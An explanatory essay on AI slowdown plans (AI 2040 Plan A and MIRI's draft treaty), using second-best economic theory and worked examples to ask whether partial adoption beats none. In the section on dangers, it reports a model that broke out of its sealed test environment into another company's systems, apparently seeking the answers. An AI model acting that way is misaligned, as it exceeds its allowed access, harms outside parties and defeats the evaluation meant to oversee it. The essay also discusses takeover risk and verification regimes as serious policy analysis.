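# Is Part of an AI Slowdown Plan Better Than None?

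## What a slowdown plan contains and how it can be done in part

A slowdown plan for artificial intelligence is a set of measures meant to delay much more capable AI until people can build it safely, with checks that each party complies. Two detailed plans exist. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until about 2040. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence for as long as safety requires, possibly decades.

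Neither is close to adoption. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 podcast interview with Kokotajlo, he and his coauthors give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20% chance of happening. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. If governments act at all, they will probably adopt some measures but not others. A chip registry might pass while a limit on training fails, or one country might sign while another stays out. Because the measures depend on one another, part of a plan may not bring a proportional share of the benefit, and some measures could do harm without the rest.

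### The danger behind the plans

Developers train a modern AI model with an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model does well on its training tasks. Running the finished model for users is called inference. A model's capability depends largely on compute and algorithms. Compute means the chips and the calculations done on them, which engineers count in floating-point operations. Algorithms are the methods developers use to turn those calculations into ability, and better ones achieve the same ability with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds every year.

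Superintelligence is AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In both plans, the greatest danger is loss of control, in which such a system pursues goals its developers did not intend and people can no longer stop or correct it. A model's goals emerge from training rather than being written by its developers, and nobody can yet read them reliably from the model's weights. Alignment is the task of making those goals match human intentions. Kokotajlo gives a recent example of a small failure. During a hacking test at OpenAI, a model broke out of its sealed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company, apparently in search of the answers. Kokotajlo expects later systems to work on goals that take months or years, and their failures to be correspondingly larger.

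Speed makes this worse, because once AI systems can do the research that improves AI systems, each generation could shorten the wait for the next, leading to an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. Both plans are meant to stop that loop before it starts. They are also meant to prevent a war between great powers and to keep a few companies or officials from seizing enormous power. Someone who rejects the premise has little reason to want either plan. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a broadly sympathetic review, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that anyone who thinks superintelligence is far away should oppose Plan A and say so.

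A government that slows its own companies while a rival carries on in secret gives up its lead and gets little safety in return. The United States and China therefore each want verification, the technical and legal means of checking that the other is keeping the deal. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that whether an AI agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether the parties can verify it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* adds that which rules negotiators consider will depend largely on which ones inspectors can check.

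Compute is the easiest thing to check. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives two reasons: inspectors can measure it, and few companies have much of it. The supply chain also depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them, and only ASML builds the lithography machines that TSMC needs. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres, which are hard to hide. Algorithms are harder to check because a researcher can carry one across a border in a notebook.

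### Plan A

Kokotajlo's team recommends Plan A but does not predict that it will happen. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. Alexander (2026), who contributed to the text, explains in the walkthrough *Introducing Plan A* that the team wanted terms that would hold even if each side tried as hard as it could to cheat.

Under the deal, Washington and Beijing first require the few firms that design and make AI chips to ship only to licensed customers, and send inspectors to check that they do. The two governments then locate the chips already in use. Most of these are in data centres that draw as much electricity as a power plant produces, and sales records lead to many of the others. The plan's estimate is that the governments would find 98.5% of the chips already in use.

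All these chips would go into monitored data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect. Devices in the data centres would show what kind of work the chips are doing. Alexander estimates that the technology is one or two years away. 80,000 Hours reports that the hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

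The next part of the plan is called total research transparency. Under it, companies publish what happens in the data centres where they train models, including the model designs, training methods and alignment techniques, but keep their customers' conversations private. Kokotajlo expects this to speed up safety research and expose hidden biases in AI systems. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *total research transparency would be nice*, describes transparency as the main way the parties decide what to regulate, since governments can bargain over a research practice only once they know it exists.

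The limits are a ban on intelligence explosions and a ceiling on how capable any model may be. Both countries raise the ceiling together and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s they hold it at about the level of the best human experts, and have large numbers of AIs at that level work on alignment inside guarded data centres. Meanwhile, companies keep building data centres and the economy grows extraordinarily fast.

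That growth is the reason for the last part. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if governments bought time, opened up research and spread AI widely "in isolation", a collapse of the deal would restart the race with far more chips than before. So each side must be able to destroy the computing power that the other has built since signing. One method is a kill switch, which stops a chip from working unless the rival country keeps sending it a code. The other is for China to build its new data centres in Canada and America to build its own in Mongolia, where the rival could disable them without attacking the owner's home territory.

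### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues want to halt AI progress, whereas Plan A would let it continue in a managed way. Under their proposal, an Executive Council of the United States and China would run the agreement, with a technical body under it. Each country would have a veto.

Its central measure is a ban on training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and may use only techniques from an approved list. Smaller runs are unrestricted. A separate cap of 10²³ applies to further training of existing models. These limits are low enough that the Chinese company DeepSeek had already exceeded them with its V3 model, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The plan limits operations as a substitute for limiting what a model can do, because no one can confidently predict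 a model's abilities before training.

Within 120 days, each country must also find and register every cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners may keep the chips, but only in declared facilities. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and production stops wherever they cannot. The technical body may check what the chips are doing with resident inspectors, cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared work. It may also restrict the cabling between chips, because training requires much faster connections than inference. If these measures don't give enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off.

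Further articles ban research on methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, on ways of training across scattered small clusters, and on more efficient AI chips. Research on specific applications such as drug discovery stays legal. To check compliance, governments would interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff in total.

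Violators face sanctions first and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on their data centres. A country must give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters before it can leave.

### What the parts need from one another

| Part | Its job | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking (both plans) | Shows where large-scale training could take place | Sales records, intelligence work and inspections |
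| Monitoring of data centres (both) | Tells permitted work from forbidden training | Chip tracking, since auditors can watch only the chips they know about |
| Caps or ceilings (both) | Slow or stop the growth of capability | Monitoring, enforcement and some brake on better algorithms |
| Public research (Plan A) | Lets outsiders judge methods and gives governments a basis for rules | Monitoring, to show that companies are publishing everything |
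| Research bans (draft agreement) | Keep better algorithms from making the cap useless | Interviews, auditors and whistleblowers |
| Destruction of new compute (Plan A) | Returns both sides to roughly their starting point if the deal fails | Knowledge of where the new chips are, and a rival able to reach them |
| Sanctions and force (draft agreement) | Deter open violations | Detection, and governments willing to act |

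The chip threshold in the draft agreement helps enforce the cap. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s running efficiently would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, where monitoring begins, and two years to perform 10²⁴, where the prohibition begins. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the chip threshold could therefore evade monitoring but would be slow to reach the prohibited level. This delay depends on the research ban. If research continued and the operations needed for a given ability kept falling to a third each year, then after two years about 1.1 × 10²³ operations would achieve what 10²⁴ had achieved at the start. The same sixteen chips could perform them in under three months.

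Plan A would require companies to publish their research on algorithms, while the draft agreement would make publishing the banned kinds an offence. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader feared that open discussion would eventually spread a learning method so efficient that modest hardware could run a superintelligence, at which point control of data centres would no longer help. Another replied that if Washington and Beijing kept such a method secret between them, each could run it without the other's knowledge. Kokotajlo added that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to assess the risks. A third proposal was to let algorithms improve and restrict the supply of chips instead, which its proponent thinks could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. A government that combined the draft agreement's training cap with Plan A's open publication would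 help researchers find ways around the cap.

### Plans S, B, C and D

Kokotajlo's team sets out four alternatives to Plan A. Plan S, for "shut it all down", stops the creation of new AI models for an unspecified time but lets people keep using existing ones. The draft agreement is close to a treaty version of Plan S. Under Plan B, the United States uses part of its lead to work on safety and sabotages Chinese AI projects to make that lead last longer. Plan C also uses the lead for safety but involves no sabotage, so its safety rules can delay development by no more than a few months. Plan D is the default, in which companies race through the intelligence explosion as fast as they can.

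The plans' letters have changed over time. Marsh's earlier guest post for the same group, *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, uses the phrase "burn the lead" for Plan B, while *AI 2040* uses it for Plan C.

### Five ways to adopt part of a plan

Partial adoption can be deliberate. Scher and colleagues sketch a path on which the two powers first issue joint declarations and track chips, then notify each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. Marsh wants the United States to start work now on a chip registry and on equipment that would restrict a data centre to inference. Some of Plan A's supporters are not very worried about partial implementation. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, calls the plan "reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation" in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, and thinks verification and very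 strong transparency would help a lot even by themselves. His view seems to conflict with Kokotajlo's warning about carrying out three of the plan's principles without the fourth, but both can be right because "partial" covers at least five situations.

The simplest way to carry out a plan in part is to leave a part out. Marsh proposes a first deal in which the United States and China open their AI progress and large data centres to each other without limiting training. Everyone can see from the first day what is missing, and the effect of leaving it out depends on what it would have done. Under this deal, each country would know more about the other's progress, but neither would have promised to slow down.

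A plan may also be partial because it leaves out a party. Kokotajlo now favours starting with American rules alone. One such rule would require leading AI companies to devote 80% of their compute to customers and 20% to research and training, which now take perhaps half. The guess is that this would slow progress by roughly 25 to 50%. American regulators could easily enforce the rule, but the outcome would depend partly on what companies and governments outside its reach do.

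A plan can also be done in part when a measure exists but is weaker than its designers intended. Both plans need an almost complete count of the world's chips. Scher and colleagues argue that a voluntary registry would fall short because some owners would refuse to join and each government would assume that the other was hiding something. Smuggling could undermine a compulsory registry in the same way. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Kokotajlo imagines Chinese officials who sincerely want a deal but cannot prove their good faith because they do not know where the smuggled chips are either. A weak measure is also easy to mistake for a strong one, so officials who rely on a registry may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

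A complete plan can end early, and it should then be judged by how long it lasted and what the world looked like when it ended. If the two powers signed in 2029 and fell out in 2033, they would keep whatever they had learned about safety, but they would resume the race with the chips they had built in between unless the destruction clause worked. Alexander names collapse as the biggest risk of going too slowly and points out that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might substantially reduce the danger but still be too short.

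Finally, a government may later remove a safeguard and keep the rest of the plan. For example, America could build its new data centres in Mongolia, as Plan A prescribes, and a new administration could then let the companies ship the chips home. This would be worse than never having had the safeguard, because the rival would have agreed to so much construction only because it could still destroy the data centres. The draft agreement makes removing a safeguard harder by requiring both members of the Executive Council to consent to any loosening of its terms, but either country can still withdraw.

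Whether part of a plan is better than none is therefore several questions, and the answer to one may not apply to another. Greenblatt's remark is about versions of Plan A that keep its core and carry out the rest less well, so it offers little guidance on a training cap with no limit on research, or on a pact that loses its destruction clause in its fifth year.

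## The theory of second best and what it proves

A government that can pass a training cap but not a research ban can achieve only part of an ideal arrangement. Economists have studied the same problem in taxes and tariffs, and their central result is the theory of second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster of the London School of Economics published in 1956. An ideal arrangement usually has to meet several conditions at once. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that when one condition can't be met, the best arrangement still available generally departs from the others too, even those the government could still meet. Meeting as many conditions as possible is therefore not a reliable way to reach the best remaining result, and it can be worse than leaving things alone.

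The idea began when Lipsey noticed that writers on trade kept finding the same theorem in different forms. He remembered Lancaster inventing a proof that same afternoon, according to *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025). The printed article contained errors in its proofs, and both men later reprinted a corrected version in which the theorem still held.

The theory's name can mislead, because the "second best" need not rank just below the ideal. In *Assessing Ideal Theories* (2015), the political theorist David Wiens points out that it is whatever is best once a condition has failed, which might rank 47th among all imaginable outcomes.

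### The theorem in symbols

The ideal in the original article is an efficient economy, in which nobody could gain without someone else losing. Efficiency requires that buyers be willing to swap one good for another at the same rate that producers can turn one into the other. Wiens's example is a coconut monopoly. A pound of apples costs $3 to produce and sells for $3, while a coconut costs $1.50 to produce and also sells for $3. Buyers therefore value a pound of apples and a coconut equally, but the resources used for the apples could produce two coconuts, so the economy grows too few coconuts.

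Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, sets out the proof in a form that applies to anything people might want to maximise. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the amounts of n different things. Let F(x₁, …, xₙ) be the value of the outcome, and let G(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 describe which combinations are possible. Write Fᵢ for the value that a little more of xᵢ would add, and Gᵢ for the resources it would use up. At the best possible point,

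Fᵢ − λGᵢ = 0 for every i,

where λ is the value of having slightly more resources. Dividing each equation by the one for xₙ removes λ and leaves the optimum conditions:

Fᵢ / Fₙ = Gᵢ / Gₙ.

Now suppose that something prevents the condition for x₁ from holding:

F₁ / Fₙ = k · G₁ / Gₙ, with k ≠ 1.

In the coconut example k is 2, because the monopolist charges twice the cost of production. A planner who cannot change this has to maximise F under two restrictions instead of one, so every equation gains a term:

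Fᵢ − βGᵢ − μHᵢ = 0.

Here β plays the part that λ played before, and μ measures how much the broken condition costs. Hᵢ is the amount by which a little more of xᵢ would disturb the forced relation between x₁ and xₙ:

Hᵢ = (FₙF₁ᵢ − F₁Fₙᵢ) / Fₙ² − k (GₙG₁ᵢ − G₁Gₙᵢ) / Gₙ².

The terms with two subscripts are cross-effects. F₁ᵢ, for instance, is the change in the value of an extra unit of x₁ when the amount of xᵢ rises. Dividing the equations as before gives the new conditions:

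Fᵢ / Fₙ = (βGᵢ + μHᵢ) / (βGₙ + μHₙ).

The right-hand side equals the old Gᵢ / Gₙ only in special cases. Because the goods affect one another, the planner can adjust xᵢ to undo some of the damage in the market for x₁, which justifies at least a small departure from the ideal amount of xᵢ.

The direction of that departure depends on the cross-effects. Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, recalls an example from the original article. A small country produces X and imports Y and Z. A fixed tariff on Z leads people to buy too little Z and too much X. If people use Y together with X, the best tariff on Y is higher than the one on Z, because taxing Y also discourages them from buying X. If they use Y together with Z, the government should subsidise Y. If Y is a substitute for both, the best tariff on Y lies between zero and the tariff on Z.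 Free trade in Y would be right if every other market were ideal, but it is wrong in all three cases.

### A monopoly that pollutes

A numerical example shows how two repairs can each do harm alone. A single company sells a good for which demand is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q the number of units sold. Each unit costs 20 to produce and causes pollution that does 50 worth of harm to other people. Welfare is the value of the goods to their buyers, minus the cost of production and the harm from pollution. Taxes and profits only move money from one person to another, so they cancel out. This gives

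W = (100Q − Q²/2) − 20Q − 50Q = 30Q − Q²/2,

which is highest at an output of 30.

An untaxed monopolist maximises its profit, (80 − Q)Q, by producing 40 units. If competitors enter, they drive the price down to the production cost of 20, and output doubles. If the government instead keeps the monopoly and charges it 50 a unit for pollution, its profit becomes (30 − Q)Q and it cuts output to 15.

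| Policy | Price | Output | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither repair | 60 | 40 | 400 |
| End the monopoly only | 20 | 80 | −800 |
| Tax the pollution only | 85 | 15 | 337.5 |
| Both repairs | 70 | 30 | 450 |

The untaxed monopoly does fairly well because its high price, like a pollution tax, discourages people from buying a harmful product. Introducing competition alone removes that restraint, while taxing the monopoly adds a second one and reduces output too far. But each change helps once the other has been made. For example, ending the monopoly causes a loss of 1,200 when pollution is untaxed but a gain of 112.5 when it is taxed.

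The tax fails on its own because it is too high for a monopolized market. A tax of 20 would lead the monopolist to produce exactly 30 and raise welfare to 450, as high as with both repairs. Any tax below 40 would be better than none. The rule that a polluter should pay the full cost of the harm is right only when the price contains no monopoly mark-up. A government that followed the rule here would do worse than one that set the tax at 20, less than half as much. One adjusted measure rarely recovers the whole loss, but it does here because there is only one quantity to get right.

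### What the theorem leaves open

Lipsey and Lancaster concluded that meeting one more of the ideal conditions may raise welfare, lower it or leave it unchanged. They did not estimate how often each happens, so the theorem does not imply that partial reform usually does harm. Their proof identifies the best point under a constraint, but whether a particular reform is an improvement also depends on the conditions before the reform.

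Lipsey, in *Generality Versus Context Specificity*, works through an example with three equally important goods, X, Y and Z. X is untaxed, and Y has a 10% tax that cannot be changed. The best tax on Z is then 4.8%, a compromise between matching X's zero tax and matching Y's 10%. Abolishing the tax on Z lowers welfare if the tax was below 9.8% and raises it if the tax was higher. The welfare loss from having no tax on Z instead of the best one is small, equivalent to about 0.02% of consumption when calculated with Lipsey's formulas.

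Lipsey and Lancaster overstated their result in one passage, where they wrote that the second-best optimum is reached only by departing from all the other conditions. Wiens notes that they proved only that fulfilling all the other conditions does not necessarily achieve that optimum.

The theorem still leaves room to judge whether a particular reform will help. Lipsey (2017), in *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules*, reads it only as a warning against using the rules of an ideal world to guide isolated reforms. He rejects some critics' reading, that governments should do nothing until they have worked out the best policy for the whole economy, and remarks that he would never have given policy advice if he believed it. Since the theorem was published, economists have learned to account for surrounding distortions when they evaluate projects. *Second‐Best Theory*, a 2017 survey,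 traces this work from early studies of isolated reforms through cost–benefit analysis to models in which the government itself has limited information.

Lipsey advises asking narrower questions, such as which policy would reach a given pollution target most cheaply, and then looking for side effects. Ng, an economist whose dispute with Lipsey appears below, objects that such narrow goals have no foundation in overall welfare. The objection matters for AI policy because a chip registry could count every chip and still leave the world worse off if governments used the count badly.

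### When piecemeal reform is safe

Economists have found several situations in which a government can safely make one reform at a time, or follow a simple rule for making several. Otto Davis and Andrew Whinston showed in 1965 that the ideal rules still hold in a part of the economy that is separable from the part with the problem. In the algebra above, if xᵢ and xⱼ have no cross-effects with x₁ or xₙ, then Hᵢ and Hⱼ are zero and the equations for both goods return to Fᵢ = βGᵢ and Fⱼ = βGⱼ, so the ideal relation Fᵢ / Fⱼ = Gᵢ / Gⱼ still holds. This requires that the two parts of the economy contain no substitutes or complements for each other's goods, and that neither harms the other, for example through pollution. Lipsey accepts the result but knows of few, if any, real cases that can be shown to fit it.

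Edward Foster and Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 1970 that welfare rises when a government shrinks all price distortions in the same proportion. They assumed constant production costs, consumers who behave like a single person, and no goods that people buy less of as they grow richer. The same approach works for the polluting monopoly. If a regulator halves the monopolist's mark-up from 40 to 20 and charges it half the cost of the pollution, the price becomes 65 and output falls to 35. Welfare rises from 400 to 437.5, which is higher than if the regulator fully corrected one problem and left the other alone.

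In 1977 Tatsuo Hatta showed that a government can also start by cutting the largest distortion to the level of the next largest. This raises welfare if the most distorted good is a substitute for every other good, consumers again behave like a single person, and the economy is stable (prices return to balance after a disturbance). In Lipsey's three-good economy, suppose the tax is 10% on Y and 5% on Z. Lowering the tax on Y to 5% raises welfare, but abolishing the tax on Z lowers it.

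These results let an official improve matters without calculating the whole optimum, but their assumptions are a weakness. Lipsey complains that general rules for piecemeal improvement often come from models that make unrealistic assumptions and include only a few of the distortions found in real economies.

### Ng's defence of simple rules

Yew-Kwang Ng accepts the theorem but thinks second-best rules are too complicated for anyone to follow. In *Towards a Theory of Third‐Best*, a reprint of a 1977 paper, Ng (2017) argues that the simple rules of the ideal world are still the best choice under "informational poverty", where officials do not know whether distortions elsewhere call for a higher or lower setting of the policy they control.

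Suppose the best tax on a good would be zero if other markets worked properly, but problems in those markets have moved it to either +4 or −4, with equal probability. Suppose also that the loss from a wrong tax is the square of its distance from the best one. If officials stay at zero, they lose 16 either way. If they try a tax of 2, they lose 4 if they guessed the right direction and 36 if they guessed wrong, an average of 20. Moving in either direction raises the expected loss. The argument depends on welfare being a concave function of the tax, so that each further step away from the best tax does more damage than the one before.

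Lipsey replies that Ng's officials start in a world where every ideal condition held until something disturbed it. Real officials inherit thousands of distortions, and the policy they are considering is rarely at its ideal setting. If the current tax is 10 and they have no idea whether the best tax is higher or lower, by Ng's own reasoning they should leave it at 10, so in Lipsey's view Ng has defended the status quo.

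Lipsey also doubts that the curve can be concave all the way. If it were, a high enough tax on peanuts could reduce a whole society's welfare to zero. Instead, people would stop buying peanuts and the damage would level off. Where the curve is levelling off, a small change in a random direction does more good than harm on average. But in Lipsey's three-good example, the curve doesn't begin to level off until the tax reaches about 106%, and he concedes that so high a rate is of little practical interest.

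Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, tries to show how much harm the simple rule can do. With a slightly different formula for welfare, if one good is taxed at 10%, abolishing any tax of up to 9.6% on another good lowers welfare. If the first tax is 100%, the figure rises to 61%. But these calculations assume that the analyst knows the other tax and people's preferences, and someone with that knowledge could work out which way to move. They therefore do not test Ng's claim, which is about what to do on average when nobody knows enough to work that out.

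Ng replied in *Theory of Third Best* (2017). Lipsey quotes him as saying that if every status quo deserved to stay, economics would be useless for public policy. Ng adds that his argument cannot justify an arbitrary starting point, because the curve may not be concave there. His example is a smoky factory that pays less tax than the harm it causes. Ng would raise the tax to match the harm without waiting to learn how the factory's output interacts with every other distortion. Lipsey would tax the factory too, but denies that this is a case of informational poverty, because everyone knows that there should be less smoke.

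In their joint *Concluding Comments to the Debate*, Lipsey and Ng agree that both theories are formally correct but disagree about whether the simple rule applies where nobody is following it yet. The answer depends on what an official who doesn't know the best tax should believe about it. If the best tax is as likely to be above the ideal value as below it, Ng is right whatever the current tax is. For example, if the best tax is either +4 or −4, keeping an inherited tax of 10 has an expected loss of 116, compared with 16 for abolishing it. If the best tax is as likely to be above the current tax as below it, Lipsey is right and the official should keep the current tax.

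Someone judging part of a slowdown plan has no obvious reason to start from either belief. Lipsey's advice is also harder to apply to AI than to a tax, which stays where it is if officials leave it alone while they learn more. AI companies can keep racing during that time.

### Does the theorem apply to a slowdown plan?

Wiens argues that the theorem can apply in any field where people judge their options by combining several criteria and have to trade one off against another. For the theorem to apply, the things being traded off must come in continuous amounts, and a small change in any of them must make only a small difference to the value of the outcome. They must also interact, because otherwise the ideal rules can still hold.

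Wiens shows that the conditions in the theorem's proof are results derived from a model, not the assumptions that went into it. A false assumption behind an ideal is therefore not enough to make the theorem apply, although many philosophers thought it was. The AI Futures Project, for example, assumes that superintelligence would arrive soon without a deal. If that is wrong, Plan A may be a bad plan, but the theory of second best would not be the reason.

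Even among derived results, only some failures have the surprising effect that Lipsey and Lancaster found. Their theorem concerns a broken balance between two quantities, such as the ratio of prices to costs in the coconut example. If the restriction instead limits a single quantity, so that x₁ cannot rise above some level, it adds a term only to the equation for x₁. Every other quantity still satisfies Fᵢ = βGᵢ, so they remain in their ideal balance with one another, although the best amount of each may change.

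Wiens's illustration of this difference fails. It describes a society whose value is the product of its freedom f, equality e and security s, subject to the limit f + e²s² = 1. Since e and s appear only multiplied together, both ideal balances reduce to the same equation, f = 2e²s². Breaking one therefore breaks the other, so the example cannot show that the second balance was still attainable but no longer desirable. The general algebra does not depend on the example.

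A slowdown plan meets these requirements poorly. The proof relies on derivatives, and a function has no derivative where it jumps. Many parts of a plan are either present or absent, such as China's signature or a kill switch in a chip. Governments could adjust other parts gradually, such as a training cap or the share of compute that companies may use for research, but even these can have sudden effects. Raising a training cap might make little difference until it was high enough for a company to build a model that could automate AI research, when a slight further increase could have a very large effect.

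Leaving out a part also isn't the kind of failure the theorem covers. It fixes the amount of one thing at zero, so it is more like a limit on x₁ than a broken balance. A government that cannot get a research ban should still compare the costs and benefits of each remaining measure in the ordinary way, as long as it works them out for a world without the ban, since they may be very different under the complete plan.

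The cases in which partial reform is safe apply no better to an AI slowdown. Data-centre monitoring depends on chip tracking, so the parts of the plan are not separable. A government could reduce several risks in proportion if it could introduce every measure gradually, but it cannot sign a treaty gradually. Cutting the largest distortion first requires a common scale for comparing problems such as secret research and chip smuggling.

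So the theorem does not show that part of a slowdown plan would do harm. A simpler point does carry over, which is that an option with more of the ideal's features can be worse than one with fewer. Wiens illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Robert Goodin. A buyer's ideal car is a new silver Rolls-Royce, but the dealer has none. The buyer may well prefer a year-old black Mercedes to a new silver Ford, even though the Ford has two of the three ideal features and the Mercedes has none. Wiens thinks such cases are too easy to establish Lipsey and Lancaster's result that approximation can fail even when every change is small and smooth. But the easy case is more relevant to a slowdown plan, because the plan's parts are more like the features of a car than like pounds of apples.

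The car and the polluting monopoly show that a part can be worse than nothing. In the monopoly example, the high price held pollution down, and competition removed that restraint. Anyone who claims that a training cap or a chip registry would do harm on its own needs to identify a similar mechanism, by naming something comparable that the measure would remove or make worse.

According to Wiens, people who want to use an ideal as a target can answer the theorem in two ways. They can give evidence that the ideal is likely enough to come about in full, which is difficult when even Plan A says it is unlikely to happen. Or they can estimate what would probably result from working towards the ideal, and compare that with the other feasible options. Once they have made that comparison, Wiens adds, an option's resemblance to the ideal gives them no further reason to choose it.

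## How to tell whether a part beats doing nothing

Comparing part of a slowdown plan with doing nothing requires a value for each possible outcome. Suppose a plan has two parts, T and E, such as transparency and enforcement. V(both) is the value of the outcome if governments adopt both parts, V(T) if they adopt only T, V(E) if they adopt only E, and V(neither) if they adopt neither. The unit can be anything people want more of. Plan A mostly uses the percent chance of a great future.

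### Complements and sign reversals

The interaction between two parts is

I = V(both) − V(T) − V(E) + V(neither).

Regrouping the terms makes this easier to interpret:

I = [V(both) − V(E)] − [V(T) − V(neither)].

The first bracket is what T adds when E is already in place, and the second is what T adds alone. If I is positive, T does more good with E than without it, so the two parts are complements. For a sign reversal, T must also do harm alone (a negative second bracket) and good alongside E (a positive first bracket). Parts with a sign reversal are therefore always complements, but complements can each be useful alone.

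| Case | Neither | T only | E only | Both | Interaction | T adds alone | T adds with E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same danger | 20 | 60 | 60 | 80 | −20 | +40 | +20 |
| Separate dangers | 20 | 40 | 36 | 72 | +16 | +20 | +36 |
| Sign reversal | 20 | 15 | 36 | 72 | +41 | −5 | +36 |

All the numbers in the table are invented. In the first row, T and E each halve the same 80% risk of disaster. Whichever part is added second has less risk left to remove, so the interaction is negative even though both parts help.

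In the second row, a great future requires people to avoid both an AI takeover and a major war. With neither part, the chance of avoiding the takeover is 40% and the chance of avoiding the war is 50%, which gives 20% for both. T raises the first figure to 80% and E raises the second to 90%. Each part helps alone, but T is worth more alongside E because preventing a takeover achieves less if a war follows anyway. Measures against separate dangers are therefore often complements, and showing that the parts of a plan work best together does not show that any of them is harmful alone.

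A government that cannot get E should refuse T only in the third row's case. The polluting monopoly was such a case, with an interaction of 450 + 800 − 337.5 + 400 = 1,312.5.

The five parts of Plan A listed earlier can be adopted in 32 combinations, counting all and none, and the value of each part depends on which others are adopted. For instance, a chip registry might help little by itself, a lot with monitoring, and less if a research ban had already stopped progress.

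### What doing nothing is worth

One of Plan A's authors puts the chance of a great future at 95% if governments carry out a ten-year version of the plan well, 50% if they impose a crude ten-year slowdown, and 20% if they don't slow down at all. The crude slowdown harshly limits everyone's compute, with no exemption for safety research, because regulators cannot distinguish it from research that makes AI more capable. These figures are one person's judgments, not results from a model or survey.

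By these figures, a crude slowdown raises the chance of a great future by 30 percentage points over doing nothing, and doing it well adds another 45. Still, the same author thinks the crude version is probably, but not robustly, better than nothing. Governments might use up the political will for a pause, lose their lead over other countries, or leave more compute in the world for a later race. An average of 50% can include such failures. For example, a crude slowdown might give a 70% chance of a great future in two-thirds of cases and only 10% in the other third, where it would be worse than nothing.

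The 95% also assumes that the plan goes well. A colleague on the team thinks an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading significantly within ten years. Eli Lifland, another author, has estimated what would happen in a more typical attempt beginning in early 2029. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide to the scenario for business executives, reports Lifland's figures and the odds that five of the authors give each plan of happening.

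| Plan | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of China | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: American regulation, no sabotage | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company spends its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D, but not in the precise numbers. Under Plan A, he thinks there is a 30% chance that people avoid a takeover but still miss a great future, perhaps because a few of them seize power. The choice of unit therefore matters. A measure that helped governments control AI but also helped one of them become a dictatorship could raise the chance of avoiding a takeover while lowering the chance of a great future.

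If governments reject a chip registry, they might still regulate their own companies or sabotage each other's, so "doing nothing" is not quite the same as Plan D either. A rough baseline without Plan A weights Lifland's chance of a great future under each remaining plan by the midpoint of the authors' odds for that plan. It comes to about 17%, compared with 10% for Plan D alone. Comparing a registry only with an all-out race would therefore overestimate its benefit. But part of that 17% comes from American regulation, which is one way of adopting part of a slowdown plan, so the baseline has to leave out whichever measure is being assessed.

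Kokotajlo and Greenblatt also disagree about how dangerous the race would be. Kokotajlo puts the chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan D at 10%, while Greenblatt puts it at 55%. Their team's estimates for Plan A all lie between 70% and 81%, so Plan A improves the odds by at least 60 points using Kokotajlo's figure for Plan D, and by at most 26 using Greenblatt's. Both recommend Plan A, but a flaw that lowered its odds by 30 points would give Greenblatt a reason to prefer the race, while Kokotajlo would still favour Plan A.

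The baseline could be worse than Plan D. Greenblatt (2025), using an earlier set of plans, estimated the risk of a takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under a Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort at safety. Estimates for the best case also differ. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A, whereas the colleague who gave the 95% figure leaves only 5% for all disappointing futures if the plan goes well.

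### Why a flawed plan is riskier in a safer world

Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, points out that the harm a flawed plan can do depends on how bad things would have been without it. His example is the extra compute that would speed up an intelligence explosion if Plan A collapsed. If the explosion is already 99% likely to cause human extinction, making it faster cannot add much risk. But if the risk is only 10%, because a shortage of compute would otherwise prevent an explosion, the extra compute from new data centres could create a danger that would not have existed.

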